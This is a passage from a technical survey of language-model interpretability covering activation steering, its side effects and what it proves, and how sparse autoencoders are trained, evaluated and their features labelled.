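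The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector. The denominator sums the variance of the activations within each group over all coordinates. Across datasets, layers and models, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, and controlling for the layer or the dataset hardly changed the correlation.

To find out what the ratio measures, they generated artificial activations from a known concept direction plus a random mix of overlapping directions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched the true direction. It was only weakly related to how many other directions were active, and unrelated to how much they overlapped. Steering may therefore fail because the vector does not closely match the concept's direction. But they built a concept direction into the artificial activations, so these results cannot rule out Braun's explanation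 that some behaviours have no single direction.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) notes that estimates based on separation do not always match how well steering works. For example, Billa (2026) found in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that a linear probe could classify activations with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

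Billa's alternative is to ask whether the model's own output step can already read the answer. The test applies this step, which normally turns the last layer's activation into word probabilities, to the activation at an earlier layer, a technique known as the logit lens. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts on which the correct word comes out on top. Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct the activation first, to find answers that are present but not yet readable. Comparing the two results gives three cases:

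- **Neither finds the answer.** The model has not yet worked it out at that layer, so no steering method should work there.
- **Only the nonlinear network finds it.** The answer is present, but the difference in means does not point towards the right word, so adding it does little. Billa suggests that SAE features might work here, but did not test this.
- **The logit lens finds it.** Adding the difference in means should work.

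Billa tested the prediction on 24 concepts, each with two possible one-word answers and about 22 prompts per answer. On five models, a concept's highest accessibility at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. For the continent a place is in, accessibility peaked at 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 on Llama 3.1 8B. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, accessibility typically peaked below 0.05, and steering changed the probability of the target answer by less than 0.01.

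Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. There were two clear exceptions. One test of odd and even numbers had an accessibility of 0.27, but its vector did not point towards the word "odd", and steering had no effect. Gender scored 0.50 and its vector did point towards "she", but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to "she" already being likely, at about 0.4, but that seems incomplete because the probability still had plenty of room to rise.

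The test also helps with choosing a layer. In Gemma 2 2B, facts became readable only in the last third of the layers. Steering with a vector for "Paris" at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while steering at layer 13, the usual middle choice, had no effect. Because so few blocks remain after layer 22, steering there is close to raising the score of the word "Paris" directly.

Behaviours such as refusal can be steered from middle layers, where the logit lens is less informative. Cheng and colleagues studied a trained Gemma vector that steered well because later heads translated it, although applying the output step directly to the vector favoured only unrelated fragments. Billa's test is therefore best suited to short factual answers, while measures of agreement and separation have more support for traits and opinions. The evidence for both is correlational and comes mostly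 from tasks with one-token answers.

### Fluency, new prompts and side effects

Strong steering can make text repetitive or incoherent. One reason is probably normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer. If the added vector is as long as the activation and at right angles to it, rescaling the sum to the activation's original length shrinks the original content to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of its size. If the vector is three times as long, 32% is left. Later layers then receive mostly the steering vector and little information about the preceding text.

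Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured the trade-off for 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on two Gemma 2 models. They scored how clearly replies expressed the target concept, and how much steering harmed fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics and other abilities. Stronger steering generally increased both the effect and the harm. On the 9B model, one method that learns a direction and a strength for each token raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the other measures fell by an average of 0.12 after normalisation. Methods that train the vector tended to do less damage for the same effect than those that only average activations. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects.

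Steering also works less well on prompts unlike those used to build the vector. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, and found that steerability was lower on average, though sets that steered well before usually still did. Vectors transferred best where the unsteered model behaved similarly with both kinds of prompt. This limits steering, because people often want a model to do something it would not otherwise do. Yang and colleagues tested English vectors on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept often appeared as strongly as it did with English prompts, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant to the question, which a check for the concept alone would have missed.

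Steering can also cause side effects while the text is still fluent. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) defined 67 behaviours, such as concision and taking initiative, and steered three models towards each one that had a working vector. They kept the steering strength within a range where the text did not break down, and a judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour had side effects on an average of about 22 to 33 others, or 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

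Many of these side effects reflected a single pattern, which accounted for about 64% of the variation and ran from brevity to initiative and detailed explanation. Longer replies alone explained at most 19% of the side effects. Steering towards a trait unrelated to safety can also change safety behaviour, even if the vector has little similarity to the refusal direction.

The angle between two vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, even with the best variant of the measure. One reason is that the angle is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a clear effect in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

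Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by accounting for the layers in between. They used ordinary text to learn a map from differences at the steering layer to differences at a later layer. They passed the vector through this map and compared the result with a linear probe for each behaviour. Without steering the model, they correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases for the side effects they flagged as major.

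Better vectors can reduce side effects but probably can't eliminate them, because directions in superposition overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* argues that some interference between concepts is therefore unavoidable.

### What successful steering proves

Making a model write Spanish by adding a vector doesn't prove that the model uses this direction whenever it writes Spanish, as Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*

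They began with a case where an edit does change something the model uses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the activation at one written state to encode the opposite bit, without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state was what the next move would produce from the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the model was computing with the edited value rather than simply being pushed towards a particular answer.

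They then tested function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads, on two ordinary tasks. Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples. In a scrambled version, the examples had the wrong answers, so the task was no longer clear. Adding the function vector restored much of the correct behaviour.

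If the vector recreates the state that the intact prompt produces, copying the real activation from the intact prompt into the scrambled prompt should work too. The vector should also work when scaled down to the size of the difference between the two prompts' activations. The table compares each intervention with copying the real activations at the same layer and every later one, which counts as 100%.

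| Change to the last token's activation at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the real activation from the intact prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the vector at the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, three other directions built from task data, including one for a different task, had effects of 61% to 67% at the same length, so the effect was not specific to the task's own vector. Length alone was not enough, since a random direction reached only 17.5%. In Llama, none of the alternatives exceeded 9%.

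Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the results don't indicate how often such mismatches occur. They also changed only the last token's activation, at one layer, and the model may spread task information over several tokens or layers. Even so, the vectors did not work by restoring the activation the model normally has at that point.

A further problem is that many different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument. For a small push, the change in the output is approximately $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each output score to each coordinate of the activation. If some direction $u$ has no effect on the output, so that $Ju = 0$, then

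$$J(v + u) = Jv$$

and no test of the output can distinguish $v$ from $v + u$. The argument is exact only for small pushes, and $J$ changes with the prompt, so $u$ would have to be ineffective on every prompt.

They tested the idea on two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding random directions at right angles to a vector made little difference to the traits in the output. In the most striking case, two sentiment vectors in Llama had a cosine similarity of $-0.54$ but gave similar scores. Since reversing a steering vector normally reverses its effect, the similar scores may only mean that neither vector did much. Cheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their vectors clearly worked despite low similarity and kept working without most of their entries.

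Successful steering therefore shows that pushing along a direction can cause a behaviour. To show that the model normally relies on that direction, a researcher needs more evidence, for example that the vector works at its natural size, or that projecting the direction out stops the behaviour where it would normally occur.

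## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and used

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network with one hidden layer, and training it to rebuild activations leaves the language model unchanged.

The first half of the network, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ and computes a value for every feature:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

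$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each feature therefore has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and a bias, which together detect something in the activation, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which it writes into the reconstruction. There are usually many more features than coordinates, so a network that used them all at once could copy its input without finding anything meaningful. To prevent this, the training loss puts a price on active features:

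$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The function $S$ measures how active the features are, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

### An example with three features

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the SAE has three features. The encoder and decoder use the same three directions, each encoder bias is $-1$, and the decoder bias is zero. For the activation $(3, 1)$, the encoder gives:

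| Feature direction | Dot product with $(3, 1)$ | Value after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 0)$ | 3 | 2 |
| $(0,\ 1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The reconstruction is $2\,(1, 0) + 1.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.96,\ 1.28)$, and its squared error is $0.04^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.08$. Keeping only the strongest feature gives $(2, 0)$, with a squared error of 2.

Using one feature instead of two makes the error 25 times as large. If each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss, the total is $0.08 + 2\lambda$ with two features and $2 + \lambda$ with one, so the one-feature version has the lower loss when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.92.

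The biases here set the second feature, which matched only weakly, to zero and correct for overlap between the directions. Without them, the values would be 3, 1 and 2.6 and the reconstruction would be $(4.56,\ 3.08)$, which is far too large because the third direction points partly along each of the other two. A real SAE can correct for overlap more flexibly because its encoder directions can differ from its decoder directions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) take the decoder direction as the better guide to what a feature represents, since an encoder direction that detects the feature well may also reflect other signals.

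An SAE can reconstruct activations well without having found the right features. The activation $(3, 1)$ is 3 times the first direction plus 1 times the second, and also 2.25 times the first plus 1.25 times the third. Both sums use two features and leave no error, so we can't tell from the reconstruction alone which pair the model uses.

### The training loop

Training repeats a few steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. Rescale them to a standard average size.
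2. Pass a batch of a few thousand activations through the SAE and compute the loss.
3. Adjust the encoder and decoder by gradient descent, then take the next batch.
4. From time to time, look for features that have stopped firing and revive them.

Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from their single-block model and found that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, OpenAI's model, using 40 billion tokens.

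Step 4 is necessary because a dead feature, one that is off for every activation, gets no gradient, so ordinary training can't bring it back. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead features to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a second loss, which trains the dead features to predict the error the live ones leave. In their tests, up to 90% of features died without such measures, compared with 7% in the 16-million-feature dictionary trained with them.

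Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak algorithm for learning dictionaries, though more powerful ones exist, because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. Finding the exact sparse combination behind an activation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, so the model is certainly not doing it. An SAE's encoder is built much like the first half of an MLP layer, so it should pick out features about as well as the model does.

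### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

Researchers usually report three numbers for an SAE. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, and it was 2 in the example before the weaker feature was dropped. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

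If the average activation in the example were zero, guessing the average would give an error of $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. The FVU for this one activation would then be 0.008 with two features and 0.2 with one.

The third number is how much the model's loss in predicting text rises when the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces the real activation $x$ at the SAE's layer and the later layers run on it. A low FVU doesn't guarantee a small rise, because a small error may lie along a direction that later layers depend on. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than those on the outputs of MLP and attention layers, although their FVU was similar. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything earlier layers have written, while a layer's output is only one addition to it.

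Some papers report how much of the loss an SAE recovers compared with replacing the activation with zeros. Using zeros makes the model's predictions so bad that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% by this measure, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

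None of these numbers measures whether the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with a separate feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, but a researcher would learn nothing from it. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory measure of quality in 2023 and didn't find one, and McDougall and colleagues still saw no consensus two years later.

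### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The obvious choice for $S$ is the number of active features, but this number does not change when the weights change slightly, so it provides no gradient. Early SAEs used the L1 penalty instead, which is the sum of the feature values:

$$S(f) = \sum_i f_i(x)$$

On its own, this penalty can be lowered without making the features sparser. Halving every feature value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplied each feature value in the penalty by the length of its direction.

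Neither fix prevents shrinkage, the tendency of the L1 penalty to make feature values too small. Take the example again with only the first feature active. Its value $f$ has to minimise

$$(3 - f)^2 + 1 + \lambda f$$

and the minimum is at $f = 3 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$ the best value is 2, although a value of 3 would reduce the squared error from 2 to 1. Half of the error in the one-feature version therefore comes from shrinkage, and only the other half from having too few features.

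Gao and colleagues checked trained SAEs for shrinkage by keeping the same features active on each token and choosing new values for them that minimised the reconstruction error. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the new values were larger on average than the original ones.

### Setting the number of active features

TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, keep the $k$ largest encoder values and set the rest to zero, so training needs no penalty and minimises only the reconstruction error. In the example with $k = 1$ and no biases, the first feature keeps its full value of 3 and the error is 1. The researcher can also choose L0 directly instead of adjusting $\lambda$ to reach it. At the same L0, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than SAEs with an L1 penalty, and the gap grew with dictionary size.

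TopK uses the same number of features for every token, however complicated the activation is. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations. Each token still uses $k$ features on average, but in one of their SAEs the number ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with very few were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, so that the features active on one text don't depend on which other texts are in the batch.

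JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature. If the encoder's result for that feature is $z_i$, then

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that with an ordinary ReLU, a feature sometimes fires weakly when its concept is absent, because $z_i$ is then usually low but not always negative. Lowering the bias prevents this, but it also reduces the feature's value when the concept is present. A threshold sets the small values to zero without changing the larger ones.

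The thresholds are harder to train because a small change in $\theta_i$ usually switches nothing on or off, so a single activation provides no gradient. Over many activations, though, a small change does switch a few borderline cases, and the average loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change in the loss from the cases in a narrow window around the threshold. The same method lets them penalise the number of active features directly. In effect, each threshold settles where keeping a borderline case reduces the error by just enough to offset the penalty $\lambda$.

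The differences among these newer designs are modest. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK SAEs, and people found randomly chosen features from both about equally easy to interpret. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels they tried, but it raised the model's loss by less than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest level.

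### Keeping broad features broad

A sparsity penalty can also change what the features mean. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for cities and another for Paris, and both should fire on a text about Paris. The SAE can activate one feature instead of two by building the "city" direction into the Paris feature, which is known as feature absorption. The city feature then fires for every city except Paris, so a researcher who uses it to detect cities will miss an obvious case.

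Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to reduce it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several nested dictionaries within one SAE, such as the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Each has to rebuild the activation without help from later features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes the reconstruction from the first $m$ features as

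$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

and the loss covers every size $m$. If the city feature is among the first 1,000 and the Paris feature comes later, the smallest dictionary can't rely on the Paris feature, so the city feature has to fire on Paris as well. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this design tends to be at or near the top in tests of detecting and removing concepts. It does not ensure that separate training runs find the same features, however.

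### Public dictionaries

Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use published ones. The main current set is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on December 19, 2025. It covers the five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, whereas the original Gemma Scope covered Gemma 2.

Every layer has separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each has about 16,000 or 256,000 features and a target L0 of 10 or 100. Four layers of each model also have residual-stream SAEs with up to a million features. Each SAE has a second version finetuned on chat data, for use with the chat version of the model. The release also includes transcoders for every layer.

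These SAEs combine JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. McDougall and colleagues also changed the sparsity penalty so that it pulls L0 towards a chosen target $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

Here $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of features active on the token. This penalty removes one of the main practical advantages of TopK, since earlier JumpReLU SAEs needed several training runs to reach a particular L0. Features active on more than 10% of tokens are often hard to interpret, and a further penalty on features that fire too often can eliminate them.

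*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes Joseph Bloom's SAEs as the standard choice for GPT-2 small, a much older model that researchers still use for experiments. These SAEs have 24,576 features at each of twelve points in the residual stream. People can browse the features of many public SAEs on the website Neuronpedia. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists more SAEs added in May and June 2026 but no successor to Gemma Scope 2 by November.

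Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which developed some of the newer SAE designs, writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritised basic research on SAEs. In the announcement, McDougall and colleagues say they are more interested in using the existing tools to debug strange behaviour and trace computations.

### Reading features and clamping them

The simplest way to use an SAE is to run a text through the model, encode the model's activations with the SAE, and list the features active on each token. Jørgensen and Hansen compare an SAE to a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. Once people or models have labelled the features, the list roughly describes what the model is representing, though some labels are wrong.

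To test what a feature does, a researcher can clamp it, which means setting its value to a chosen number $c$ while the model runs. Jørgensen and Hansen give the procedure, which they take from Templeton and colleagues. First, compute the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Then change the feature's value, decode, and add the missing part back:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad x' = \hat{x}_{\,f_i = c} + e$$

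Without $e$, the intervention would also replace the whole activation with an imperfect copy, and the damage from that could look like an effect of the feature. Because only one term of the reconstruction changes, the result simplifies to

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

Clamping therefore steers along the feature's decoder direction, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was. In the example, clamping the third feature to 5 turns $(3, 1)$ into $(5.04,\ 3.72)$.

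Clamping the same feature to zero gives $(2.04,\ -0.28)$, which still has a component along the feature's direction. The dot product with $(0.6, 0.8)$ falls from 2.6 to 1, not to zero, because the encoder's bias had subtracted 1 from the feature's value and clamping therefore removes only 1.6. Projecting the direction out would bring the dot product to zero.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2023, SAEs had mainly been shown to work on small models, and it was unclear whether they would work on large ones. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Dead features were a serious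 problem in the larger SAEs. They made up 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the second and 65% in the largest.

One feature in the largest dictionary fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to mentions of the bridge in several other languages and to pictures of it, even though the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its highest recorded value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. In the same week, Anthropic let the public talk to a version with the feature turned up, called *Golden Gate Claude*.

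Another feature fired on errors in computer code, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in ordinary English. Clamping it to a high value made Claude report an error in code that worked. Clamping it to a strongly negative value made Claude ignore a real bug and give the output that the correct code would have produced. This is better evidence for the interpretation than a list of matching texts, because the researchers had interpreted the feature from the texts that activated it and then correctly predicted its effect elsewhere.

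However, the clamped values were usually far outside the normal range. Templeton and colleagues suspect this was necessary because related features normally fire together, but they were changing only one. The same caution applies here as to steering vectors that work only at many times their natural size. At around 100 times a feature's normal maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

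They also thought that even 34 million features might be orders of magnitude too few. They estimated that finding all the features in every layer with the same methods would take much more computing power than training Claude.

### One set of features for a whole turn

A reply of 500 tokens with 100 active features per token produces 50,000 feature values. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls such lists unwieldy for studying long conversations, and notes that many of the features concern syntax or particular words. A turn-averaged SAE avoids this by averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation, then rebuilding only that average:

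$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn. The average has the same dimension as a single activation, so the SAE doesn't need to change. Averaging mostly cancels out details specific to one token and keeps a topic or tone that persists through the turn. Persona vectors, which also come from averages over whole answers, helped inspire the idea.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained a turn-averaged SAE on Qwen2.5 7B, with 32,768 features and an average of 128 active. They compared it with an ordinary SAE of the same size and with a nested SAE, in which half of the features were also trained to reconstruct the turn's average. The table gives the reconstruction error as a fraction of the activations' average squared length, so a reconstruction of all zeros would score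 1.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged SAE is therefore useless for single tokens, and the ordinary one is poor at averages.

In one example from Der and colleagues, the model gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the answer is 88. The ordinary SAE's top features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's top features included one for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle. They chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, so they also ran two larger tests on 2,000 replies.

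In the first, a judge model was given a list of feature labels and had to pick the matching reply out of ten. It was right 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE's features, ranked by their highest value on any token, and 74% of the time with the turn-averaged ones. In the second, the judge saw a summary of the reply's content, style and purpose, and chose the list that described it more completely. It preferred the turn-averaged features 80% of the time. So ordinary features are better for identifying a particular text, while turn-averaged features are better for describing its general character.

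The size of the second advantage is uncertain. When Der and colleagues wrote the start of the judge's answer to control its format, its preference for the turn-averaged features fell to about 50%, although a different judge model still favoured them under both formats. The turn-averaged features also scored slightly higher on a measure of similarity between the labels and the summaries, which needed no judge. They scored 0.663, compared with 0.647 for the ordinary features ranked by their total across the reply. The labels may account for some of the difference, because the labelling model was given whole turns for one SAE and highlighted tokens for the other.

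## How autoencoder features are labelled, and how far the labels can be trusted

Each feature in a trained SAE has only a number, such as 6510, and no label. To find out what feature 6510 responds to, a researcher runs the language model on a large amount of ordinary text and reads the passages where the feature fires most strongly.

The feature's decoder direction can also help label it. Applying the model's output step to this direction, as the logit lens does to an activation, shows which words the feature promotes directly. This works best in late layers. These words don't always match the texts that activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a late-layer feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern.

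People can't read passages for millions of features, so language models now write most labels. Paulo and colleagues built a widely used pipeline for this:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens and record where each feature fires.
2. Show another model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed.
3. Ask it for a short description of the pattern, which becomes the label.
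4. Give the label to a scorer, also a language model, and test how well it can predict where the feature fires in other passages.

The first three steps cost about $200 per million features. The short passages make it hard to label features that depend on longer stretches of text.

### What the scores measure

There are three common ways to carry out the last step.

| Score | The scorer's task | What it can miss |
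|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide which passages activate the feature | Whether the label identifies the right token |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label | Whether the label identifies the right context |
| Simulation | Predict the feature's activation on every token | Weak activations and false alarms, because it is expensive and usually covers few passages |

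The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues compared scoring methods with human ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

The same label can score very differently under different scoring methods. One feature that often fired on "is" was labelled as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. This label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised the marked verbs, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in almost any passage. A label for web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer also had to predict which parts of the address activated the feature.

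All three scores depend on which passages are chosen, and the choice can easily leave out weak activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored each feature on only 640 tokens, usually half from its strongest passages and half from random text, because so few tokens of random text alone would rarely contain a strong activation. But a label that fits the strongest passages can still be wrong for the rest.

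Paulo and colleagues found that labels were better on average when they were based on passages of every activation strength, rather than only the passages that activated the feature most strongly. One feature's strongest passages were about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A label based on those passages scored 0.74 on a detection test that covered all activation strengths. A label based on the broader sample also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. The broader sample didn't always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, it led the labelling model to write a worse label, which scored 0.54, compared with 0.89 for the label from the strongest passages.

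The non-activating passages can also make the test too easy. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of text, so a random passage where a feature doesn't fire probably doesn't contain the word it responds to. The test then can't distinguish a feature for a word in a particular context from a feature for the word in general.

A simple rule may even pass the test without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The site had cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation nearly always fell on the ninth token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the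 labels.

The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks in non-activating passages were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. There is also little sign that the language models used the shortcut, because they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. On new passages cut at random positions, one scorer's simulation score was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore carry information, but a high score is good evidence only if it beats what a scorer could get without them. Comparisons between SAEs are also unreliable. According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the choice of text and examples affected scores more than the design of the SAE.

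### Features that split, and features with gaps

As a dictionary grows, several narrow features may replace one broad one, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found two features for words starting with L in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. Both labels are accurate, and the split may be useful, but a researcher who finds only one of the features will miss half of the concept. Because of splitting, a larger dictionary also contains fewer new concepts than its size suggests. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* cites a finding that when a dictionary's size was doubled, only a third of the larger dictionary's features represented new concepts.

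Absorption, as with the city feature that does not fire on Paris, is more misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a "starts with L" feature that may not fire on "lion" if the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 in Gemma 2 2B fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "S" direction. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the "S" part from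 its direction.

The sparsity penalty causes this, as it does in the Paris example. In an artificial dataset, Chanin and colleagues found absorption when one concept occurred only alongside another, but not when concepts occurred independently.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption occurs when a general feature, such as one for words starting with S, fails to fire on a particular case, such as "short", because a more specific feature fires instead. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The usual scores are unlikely to reveal it, because "short" accounts for few of the words starting with S and may not appear in a random sample of passages where the feature doesn't fire. This matters most if people rely on a feature to catch every case of a behaviour, such as deception.

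The main remedy is Matryoshka training, which uses nested dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* repeated the artificial test with a larger hierarchy of concepts. The standard SAE's broad features stopped firing whenever a narrower one fired, while the Matryoshka SAE's kept firing. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs also had much less absorption but slightly higher reconstruction error. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that they also reduced splitting, but did not eliminate either absorption or splitting.

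### Features that change between training runs

If an SAE found the model's own concepts, training it again from a different random start should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia 160M, an open model, by training two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on the same data in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

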